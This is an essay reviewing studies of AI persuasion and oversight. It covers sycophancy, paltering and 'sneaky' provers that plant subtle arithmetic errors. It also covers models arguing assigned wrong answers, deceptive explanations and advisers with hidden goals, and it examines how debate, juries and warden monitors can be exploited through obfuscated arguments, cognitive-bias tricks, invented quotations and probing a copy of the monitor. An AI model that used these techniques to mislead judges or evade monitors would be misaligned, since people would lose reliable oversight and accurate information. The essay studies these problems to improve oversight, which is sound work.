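The critics have the better case about ordinary training. A developer would normally give the model the text it is asked about, and a model that can find the right answer can easily win approval by giving it. However, the critics did not repeat the human study, so their result shows that the newer model gave fewer wrong answers, but not whether people found the remaining 28% more convincing than before.

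The faults matter less for the question of adversarial arguments, because a persuader defending a false conclusion can't gain approval by being right. Wen and colleagues' model was in much the same position, since it could only argue better for whichever answer it had picked. Their human results are therefore reasonable evidence that arguments optimised against a surrogate can transfer to people, but weak evidence that standard training usually produces such arguments.

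### Agreeing with the judge

Training for approval can also lead to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Suppose a user is right about 70% of questions and approves every answer that agrees with them and half of those that don't. A model that always gives the correct answer gets approval 85% of the time. A model that always agrees with the user gets approval every time but is right only 70% of the time. Training on this user's approval would favour the second model, even though the user never asked for flattery and accepts half of all corrections.

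Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which training a model to give helpful responses made it more sycophantic. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the reading experiment, but they accept that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. They distinguish this from training on the ratings of paid annotators, who have less reason to reward an answer for pleasing them.

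Sycophancy mostly preserves errors that people already make. The model only has to find out what the judge believes and defend it, so it can raise the false-positive rate without changing anyone's mind. This is much easier than persuading someone of a surprising falsehood. Similarly, people in the belief-bias experiments accepted invalid arguments mainly when they already believed the conclusion.

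An answer can also win approval by misleading people without stating a falsehood. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using literally true statements to give a false impression).

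### Solutions written to fool a small checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers. This large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. Half the time, the researchers told the prover to be helpful and rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. The rest of the time, they told it to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for convincing wrong ones. After each round, they trained a new verifier on examples from earlier rounds, including wrong solutions that had fooled a verifier.

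The sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length. A later one answered a problem about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so rounding up gave four gallons instead of three, and each flatmate paid $100 instead of $75. Every other step was correct, and its explanation that nobody can buy part of a gallon made the result look careful.

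The evidence that these solutions also misled people is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people had one minute to judge each solution. They labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but this share fell in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain the fall. Practice would have raised the share and might have hidden a larger fall. In the same pilot, Kirchner and colleagues tested a prover rewarded only for being convincing, whether or not it was correct. They found no significant change in people's accuracy from round to round.

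The helpful prover's solutions were tested much more thoroughly. Seventy-five contractors gave nearly 16,000 verdicts, with 45 seconds for each and no scratch paper or calculator. As the rounds went on, the contractors judged these solutions faster and more accurately. Solutions that a small model could check more easily were also easier for people to check, so the model worked as a surrogate for people in at least this respect.

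The contractors also judged solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. These grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were usually right. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. So a rise in human error after training may only mean that a model's solutions have become harder to follow, and doesn't prove that the model has learned to persuade.

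The helpful prover was easier to follow but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

### Arguing for an assigned answer

A language model can mislead people without being trained to. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) simply told models which answer to argue for. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions covering trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the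 wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the assigned answer. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
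| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Relative to how much people's accuracy could rise or fall, both models were better at helping people than at misleading them. Claude removed 41% of the errors people would have made alone when it argued for the truth, and spoiled 22% of their correct answers when it argued for a falsehood. The figures are 34% and 23% for DeepSeek, and 26% and 11% for humans. In percentage points, both models seem better at misleading, but as Liu and colleagues point out, people who already get 70% of questions right have only 30 points to gain and 70 to lose.

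In this quiz, a person's agreement with their persuader was only modest evidence that the persuader was right. With Claude, people chose the persuader's answer 82.4% of the time when it was right and 44.9% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The ratio for human persuaders was about 2.1, so agreement was slightly weaker evidence with Claude, which was more persuasive than they were.

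Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used harder questions, mostly about physics and probability. Students got only 47% of them right in a preliminary test. In the experiments, people answered the questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each before giving a final answer. Language models had little advantage when they argued for the truth. They had an advantage only when people had been very confident in their original answer, and they had none when the adviser stated an answer without discussion.

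The two studies are consistent if truth helps a persuader mainly because it matches what the judge already knows. A judge who knows half the facts can tell that a false argument doesn't fit them. When people do no better than guessing on a question, they have little to check an argument against, so a false argument may persuade them about as well as a true one. The questions people most need advice on are often like this.

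Some participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 21% of the time if they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they didn't. Without this feedback, an assistant that was always right persuaded people only 38% of the time, so they had not worked out from the arguments alone which assistant to trust.

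In the quiz, by contrast, people became warier of Claude. Their agreement with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their agreement with its right answers hardly changed. Those who had stayed confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. People could tell when Claude was wrong because they already knew some of the answers.

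Jones and colleagues also found that people followed language models more often than human advisers, 83% of the time compared with 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, but advisers were not randomly assigned to use it, so some may have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

### Explanations of wrong answers

People often ask a language model to explain an answer they already have, and that answer may be wrong. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) instructed three models to argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. When the question was what the government sometimes has too much of, the expected answer was "control", but GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble".

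Three people rated how convincing each wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53. Claude's and GPT-3.5's raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10, though these changes were also statistically significant. The ratings are a rough measure, since the average before reading ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 depending on which model's explanation came next, a larger difference than any explanation made. Many second-best answers were also defensible, so a higher rating was not always a mistake.

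People rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. But when Ajwani and colleagues had another model look for persuasive tactics, it found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's explanations for these questions. In 90% it found comparisons that made the wrong option look better than the others.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared deceptive explanations with honest ones. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate whether news headlines or trivia statements were true. An AI system then called each statement true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation. False verdicts changed beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest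 ones.

This may be partly because a liar can supply details. For one false headline about an organisation announcing an event, the honest explanation could only deny that the announcement had been made, while the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour and named one of the stops.

However, the paper mislabels at least one trivia item. It classes "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment used the same labels, participants who believed this explanation were right, and any similar mistakes would make deception look more effective than it was.

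Persuasive explanations may also fail to help when the advice is mostly good. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made decisions using fairly accurate AI predictions. Explanations made them rely on the predictions more, but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when given persuasive explanations than when given neutral ones or none. People probably followed the predictions more often even when their own judgement was better.

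### More persuasive, or only better written?

Judges may approve more of a trained model's answers because the model exploits weaknesses in their judgment, or because it writes better. If better writing were the only cause, they should also approve more of its correct answers. Wen and colleagues' figures can be used to check this.

Evaluators approve some right answers and some wrong ones, and their errors are the wrong answers they approve plus the right answers they reject. Subtracting errors from approvals therefore leaves approved right answers minus rejected right answers. If the model's accuracy stays the same, each extra right answer that evaluators approve is one fewer that they reject, so the difference rises by two. The change in approved right answers is then half the rise in approvals minus half the rise in errors.

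| Task and surrogate | Rise in approval | Rise in errors | Change in approved right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 15.6 points | −4.8 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 7.4 points | +1.0 point |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 14.4 points | About 0 |

These results are approximate because accuracy changed slightly. Almost all the additional approval went to wrong answers, which is evidence against the idea that better writing made everything more acceptable. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were often incoherent, so better writing could improve them the most. A model that merely stops contradicting itself becomes more convincing without exploiting any special weakness in human judgement.

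Other evidence suggests that style explains only part of Claude's persuasiveness. Claude averaged 70 words in each quiz conversation, while human persuaders averaged 14, and it used longer sentences and harder vocabulary. When Liu and colleagues analysed several features together, length did not significantly explain Claude's advantage, but words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", explained part of it. DeepSeek used these words even more often but was less persuasive overall, so certainty can't be the whole explanation.

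Danry and colleagues controlled for style more directly. Their honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, tone, reading level or subjectivity. People still found explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the conclusion, so they were responding to the reasoning as well as the writing. The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and filtered them for relevance and repetition, but did not search for the most persuasive. The experiment therefore shows what deceptive explanations can do without much optimisation, but not how much more persuasive a search would make them.

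Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover was trained to produce convincing errors, and by the last round it wrote in much the same style as the helpful prover. A small model trained to tell their solutions apart did so almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but little better than chance throughout the last. A flawed pilot with ten people is too small to show how much such errors mislead human readers who can no longer recognise them by style.

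## Whether an opposing debater protects the judge

The persuaders in these experiments argued unopposed, so nobody pointed out the invented statistics, or the division that came out at 3.25, to a reader who missed them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate with a second AI system as a remedy. The second system wins only if the first loses, so it has a reason to look for errors and show them to the judge.

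### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The judge in a debate decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Neither system has to lie, and both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, and training systems to win should make them honest.

Suppose one debater claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The debater must also say how many are below 500 and how many above. At least one of those counts must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in two, and so on. After about ten steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking whether it is prime. Apart from that check, the judge only has to add the debater's counts, not count the primes.

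An opposing debater protects the judge only if the judge answers the last question correctly and follows the rules. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges in the original proposal automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. Irving and colleagues worried that belief bias might stop people from doing this when they already believed the lie. They thought that if judges were good enough, only the debaters' skill would limit debate, but they did not know whether people are that good. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that on questions such as which immigration policy is better, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute.

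"AI safety via debate" (2018) tested debate only on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The paper says this was probably because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. An opponent who recognizes a lie may therefore be unable to expose it if the rules exclude the necessary evidence.

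### Debaters who know more than the judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with language models, using science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. One debater argued for the right answer to a question about the story and the other for a wrong one. Both could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help, 78% with a lone adviser and 88% with a debate. The figures for machine judges were 48%, 54% and 76%.

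The researchers also made the persuaders more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a language model rated highest. This made machine judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a lone adviser. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers, so lone advisers had more to gain from trying out deceptive arguments. In a debate, the opponent can quote passages against a deceptive argument. The results with human judges come from highly optimised debaters, so they don't show whether people also judge more accurately as debaters become more persuasive.

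The verified quotations were essential because, as the researchers point out, a liar could otherwise have made up a different story without judges being able to tell. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly and chosen poor quotations. Debate also loses much of its advantage when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate is then not significantly better than letting a weak machine judge answer alone.

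As persuaders improve, the advantage of truth may grow or shrink depending on whether they face an opponent and have verified quotations. Jones and colleagues studied advisers who had neither. They found that truth had a smaller advantage with language models than with human advisers, and suggest that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

### Tricks planted in detective debates

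Two studies from October 2026 tested debate on people and seem at first to disagree. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) used four detective puzzles with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original puzzle had thought guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to make first impressions dominate (anchoring), to add logical fallacies or jargon, or to make them longer. Each of 369 people read one debate and judged which suspect was guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

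The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers measured this shift from a neutral midpoint, so people chose a side about 17 points more often when it used the trick than when its opponent did. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The largest was for length, but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some people may have been responding to that reason rather than the length.

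Liu and colleagues first showed each debate to six AI judges. They kept it only if the trick moved at least one judge in the intended direction and none the other way, and otherwise rewrote it. This was a light search against surrogate judges, so the debates were not typical examples of the techniques. The selected debates also influenced people.

But the opponent never answered the tricks, because the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches and left the other side's rebuttal addressing the original argument. The experiment therefore shows that a trick can work on a judge who hears both sides, but not whether it would work if the opponent pointed it out. The 88 people who later identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, which suggests that exposing a trick might help. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict,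 and people may have been more willing to call a side biased if they had already rejected it.

People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Speaking order may not be the cause, because the accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

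Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked whether reading a debate leaves people better informed. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from. The experiment had 507 participants across five versions, including one with a single adviser instead of two debaters.

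| How people reached a verdict | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with a lone adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after a debate were statistically significant, while the lone adviser made no significant difference. But the people who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate alone, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. Their accuracy clearly improved, but it may still have been no better than guessing.

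The voting figures come from a reanalysis of existing verdicts. Weighting votes by confidence can help because people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Letting people discuss the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

AI judges gained much less. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Copies in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

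The two human studies are compatible because they measured different things. Carro and colleagues compared people's verdicts before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without a trick. Suppose judges are 58% accurate after an ordinary debate, and a trick shifts their accuracy by 9 points in favor of the side that uses it. Judges would then be right 67% of the time if only the honest side used the trick and 49% if only the liar did. If both sides used equally effective tricks, the effects would roughly cancel out and accuracy would stay near 58%.

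An opponent can therefore help people on average without making manipulation useless. A search for persuasive arguments may still find better tricks for false answers than for true ones. Neither study tested this, because neither used debaters trained to persuade human judges. Carro and colleagues say that their results describe average debates, not the worst that a persuader could produce. The detective study also had no lone adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether the tricks would have worked better without an opponent.

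### Training two models against each other

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model learned to impersonate its judge, also included training with an opponent. One model played both roles, writing a solution to a mathematics problem as solver and arguing as critic that the solution was wrong. A weaker, fixed judge read both and gave eight separate verdicts. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

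With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and rewarding correct answers. The gain was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell as training continued. This stability makes debate more useful than the two extra points suggest, because developers would not know when to stop training on real tasks with no answer key.

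However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time. The researchers report that accuracy then collapsed. Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. Against a weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic won over the judge with spurious objections.

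Kenton and colleagues accept some exaggeration from the critic because they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who must make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. A critic that misleads the judge makes it reject correct solutions, which is less dangerous than accepting false ones. But a critic that wins every time gives the solver no incentive to be right. The 150-word limit is also a drawback, since some real errors take longer to explain.

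Knowing whether a solution was correct was also not enough to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained only for that.

### When both sides are wrong

Khan, Liu, Carro and their colleagues always gave the judge one right answer and one wrong one. Outside an experiment, both answers may be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako allowed for this by having two models write their own answers and letting the judge accept both, either or neither. On programming tasks, with GPT-5-mini as both debaters and the smaller GPT-5-nano as the judge, the false-positive rate was 30% when the judge saw only the answers, 39% when each model defended its own answer separately, and 90% when the models debated.

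When both answers were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after two separate defences. Elasky and Nakasako think that the judge sees two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. That assumption was usually safe on these tasks, since both answers were correct 82% of the time. But it fails when neither debater knows the answer, because each then has a wrong answer to defend and little reason to tell the judge that neither has solved the problem.

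A critic with no answer of its own avoids this difficulty. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer while another said whether it agreed with that answer. They tried five pairings of debater and judge on programming and logic problems. In three pairings, the critic cut the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with a lone adviser. In the other two, it made no difference.

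The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to show that this holds generally. More rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent opinion.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent can also fail to protect a judge who makes no mistakes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often produce what they called an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

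When a number is the product of two large enough primes, a fast test can show that it is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A liar claims that such a number is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which, so the honest debater can only guess and has a one in ten chance of picking the range that contains the factor. If the liar divides the chosen range into ten, and then does so once more, the honest debater has a one in a thousand chance of guessing correctly all three times. Otherwise the debate ends at a range that contains no factor, the judge correctly confirms this, and the liar wins.

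The 2018 theory avoided the problem by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the error. Requiring a debater to write out every step in a form people can check would also avoid it, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long even for an AI system to produce. Judges also can't reject every argument that nobody has managed to check, because many correct arguments are equally hard to check.

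### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed rules under which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that part until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it was right about the direction, and loses the same amount if it was wrong.

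In the example, the estimator can say that each of the ten statements is 90% likely to be true, while being certain that one of them is false. Suppose the liar picks a statement at random and says that 90% is too low. For simplicity, suppose also that the judge can check the statement directly. The liar gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. The average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw no longer helps the liar. If the number were prime, an honest prover would gain 0.1 every time from an estimator who said 90%.

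Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from profiting in this way, using not much more computation than the prover. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the first version of their main theorem. The computation limit in the proof grows about eightfold with each additional part a claim is split into, so the prover must split each claim into only a few parts at a time.

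The rules also reject some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one in which small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If the probability that each part is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, so a 5% doubt about each step could become a 50% doubt about the conclusion. When two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4.

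Fragile arguments weaken the incentive to be honest. The proof shows that an honest prover earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With a ρ of 4 and five splits, that is 1/4,096, although the reward from the last round alone can be as high as 1. Such a small advantage might be hard to detect during training among random variations in the reward.

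The theorem also assumes that the judge answers the final question correctly. The estimator's probabilities protect against a flaw that nobody can find, but not against one that the judge sees and accepts. Irving's later proposal addresses the second kind of flaw by letting an opponent overrule some of the judge's answers.

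## How judges can be made harder to exploit

Debate relies on a judge answering the last question correctly, so it matters whether judges can become harder to mislead. Some evidence supports several remedies, including giving judges outside help and warning them in advance, but most of these remedies also make judges less willing to accept correct arguments.

### Adding more judges

Suppose three judges each independently get 20% of questions wrong, and the majority decides. All three are wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time and exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of the time, so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Larger juries are wrong even less often. But on questions that each judge is more likely than not to get wrong, adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely.

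| Judges | Majority error if each errs 20% of the time | Majority error if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 68.3% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 75.3% |

The judges may also make the same mistakes. If all three get the same 20% of questions wrong and the rest right, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, just like a single judge. A persuader who learns to target those questions wins every time, even against 300 judges who make the same mistakes.

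In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy for debaters who steer towards a judge's blind spots. Voudouris expects juries to help when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated. When jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it, as in the last column of the table.

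Machine judges seem to share too many errors for juries to help much. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model. Three independent judges who were each right 89% of the time would have reached about 97%. Picking judges with different weaknesses might work better, but that would require knowing in advance which questions each judge gets wrong. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from enlarging panels of machine judges from three to seven. After a debate, majority votes by their human juries were barely more accurate than individual judgments.

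A jury can also require unanimity to accept an argument. If three independent judges each accept 20% of arguments for false conclusions, all three would accept only 0.8% of them. But if each judge also rejects 20% of arguments for true conclusions, the jury would reject almost half of those arguments.

### Forming a view before hearing the answer

Machine judges accepted far fewer wrong answers when they wrote down their own solution first, provided they could solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who mostly could not solve the problems they were judging. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first said how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers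 were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

Reading GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it, and so did the research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research was of some use. But participants finished with 73% or 74% of the questions right, depending on the group, and they would have got 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer without looking anything up.

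Several participants said they had concluded that the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it. That is reasonable only if their search would probably have turned up a mistake. One group also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of these questions would help a non-expert discover the error. This group did no better than the group without the questions.

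Every participant gave an initial opinion, so the experiment can't show whether this helped, but it does show that an initial opinion isn't enough to protect people who know little about the subject. They have no firm answer to compare with the one they are checking, and can easily abandon a guess.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people were right most often when they did not consult the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

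Deferring to a model only on questions one can't answer can look like good judgement. Someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest gets 75% of two-option questions right. If a model is also right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, deferring to it on the unknown half raises the person's score to 87.5%. That is higher than the model's own score, even though the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. If the model argues for the wrong answer every time, the person's score drops to 50%.

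### A third party that warns the user

A judge who cannot spot a trick may do better if someone else points it out. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people four decisions to make with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files a coding assistant could open, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. For some participants, a second, weaker language model, called the warden, read the conversation and sent them private warnings, but it could not block the adviser's messages.

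Advisers with hidden goals got their way 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks. In the hiring task it fell by 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

The warden also raised false alarms about honest advisers, which made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the appropriate decision. In the hiring task, it tended to flag discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. Whether the warden helps overall depends on how common dishonest advisers are. If 50 of every 1,000 advisers have a hidden goal, it prevents about 18 bad decisions and causes about 82. It prevents more than it causes only if more than about one adviser in five is dishonest. This comparison gives every decision equal weight, but some may matter less than others. In the file task, for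 example, people who refused an honest request often offered to upload the specific files instead, so they lost little.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations with language models in place of the users. Advisers with hidden goals succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. The weaker warden was nearly as useful as the stronger one. But the warden is also a judge that makes errors, and nobody had trained these advisers to get past it. A persuader who could test messages on a copy of the warden might find some that it does not flag.

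Specific warnings may help people act on a vague suspicion. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a chat window that names the manipulative tactic in each message and highlights the words involved. During its design, one user described feeling pushed without knowing how, like the participant in the card experiments who sensed a mistake but could not find it. In the main experiment, with 488 people, those who saw the labels moved 78% less towards the adviser's goal. Because every adviser was manipulative, the experiment could not measure how often the labels would turn people against good advice.

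### Expertise and reflection

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers, who spend years learning to evaluate arguments, resist irrelevant influences better than other people do. They found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced others.

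In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce the effect of presentation order on moral judgments. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some of the dilemmas involved a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In one version, you can save them by switching the boxcar to a track where it will kill one person. In another, you have to push someone in front of it. People who read the switch version first gave both actions the same moral rating 24% of the time, compared with 45% for people who read the push version first.

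The researchers also described a disaster that would kill, say, 800 people, and offered a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the researchers stated the outcomes as deaths, but 32% did when they stated them as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. If one option is better, at least 44% of the philosophers chose wrongly, averaged over the two wordings.

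One possible defence is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two descriptions different in meaning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because experts on the problem should know that the numbers are exact, and the wording influenced them too. Half the participants were told to reflect and to consider other ways of describing the case. They took up to twice as long, but the order and the wording influenced them as much as the other participants.

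A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, was slightly more favorable to philosophers. It tested five kinds of misleading wording on moral philosophers and laypeople. Only the wording about numbers saved or lost clearly influenced the philosophers, while a second kind also influenced laypeople. Across all five kinds, however, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

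These dilemmas have no answer key, so philosophers rarely find out when they have made a mistake. Expertise seems to help more when it lets people check the content, as when irrelevant brain science failed to impress neuroscientists. Feedback may also help. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people less than half as often when they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

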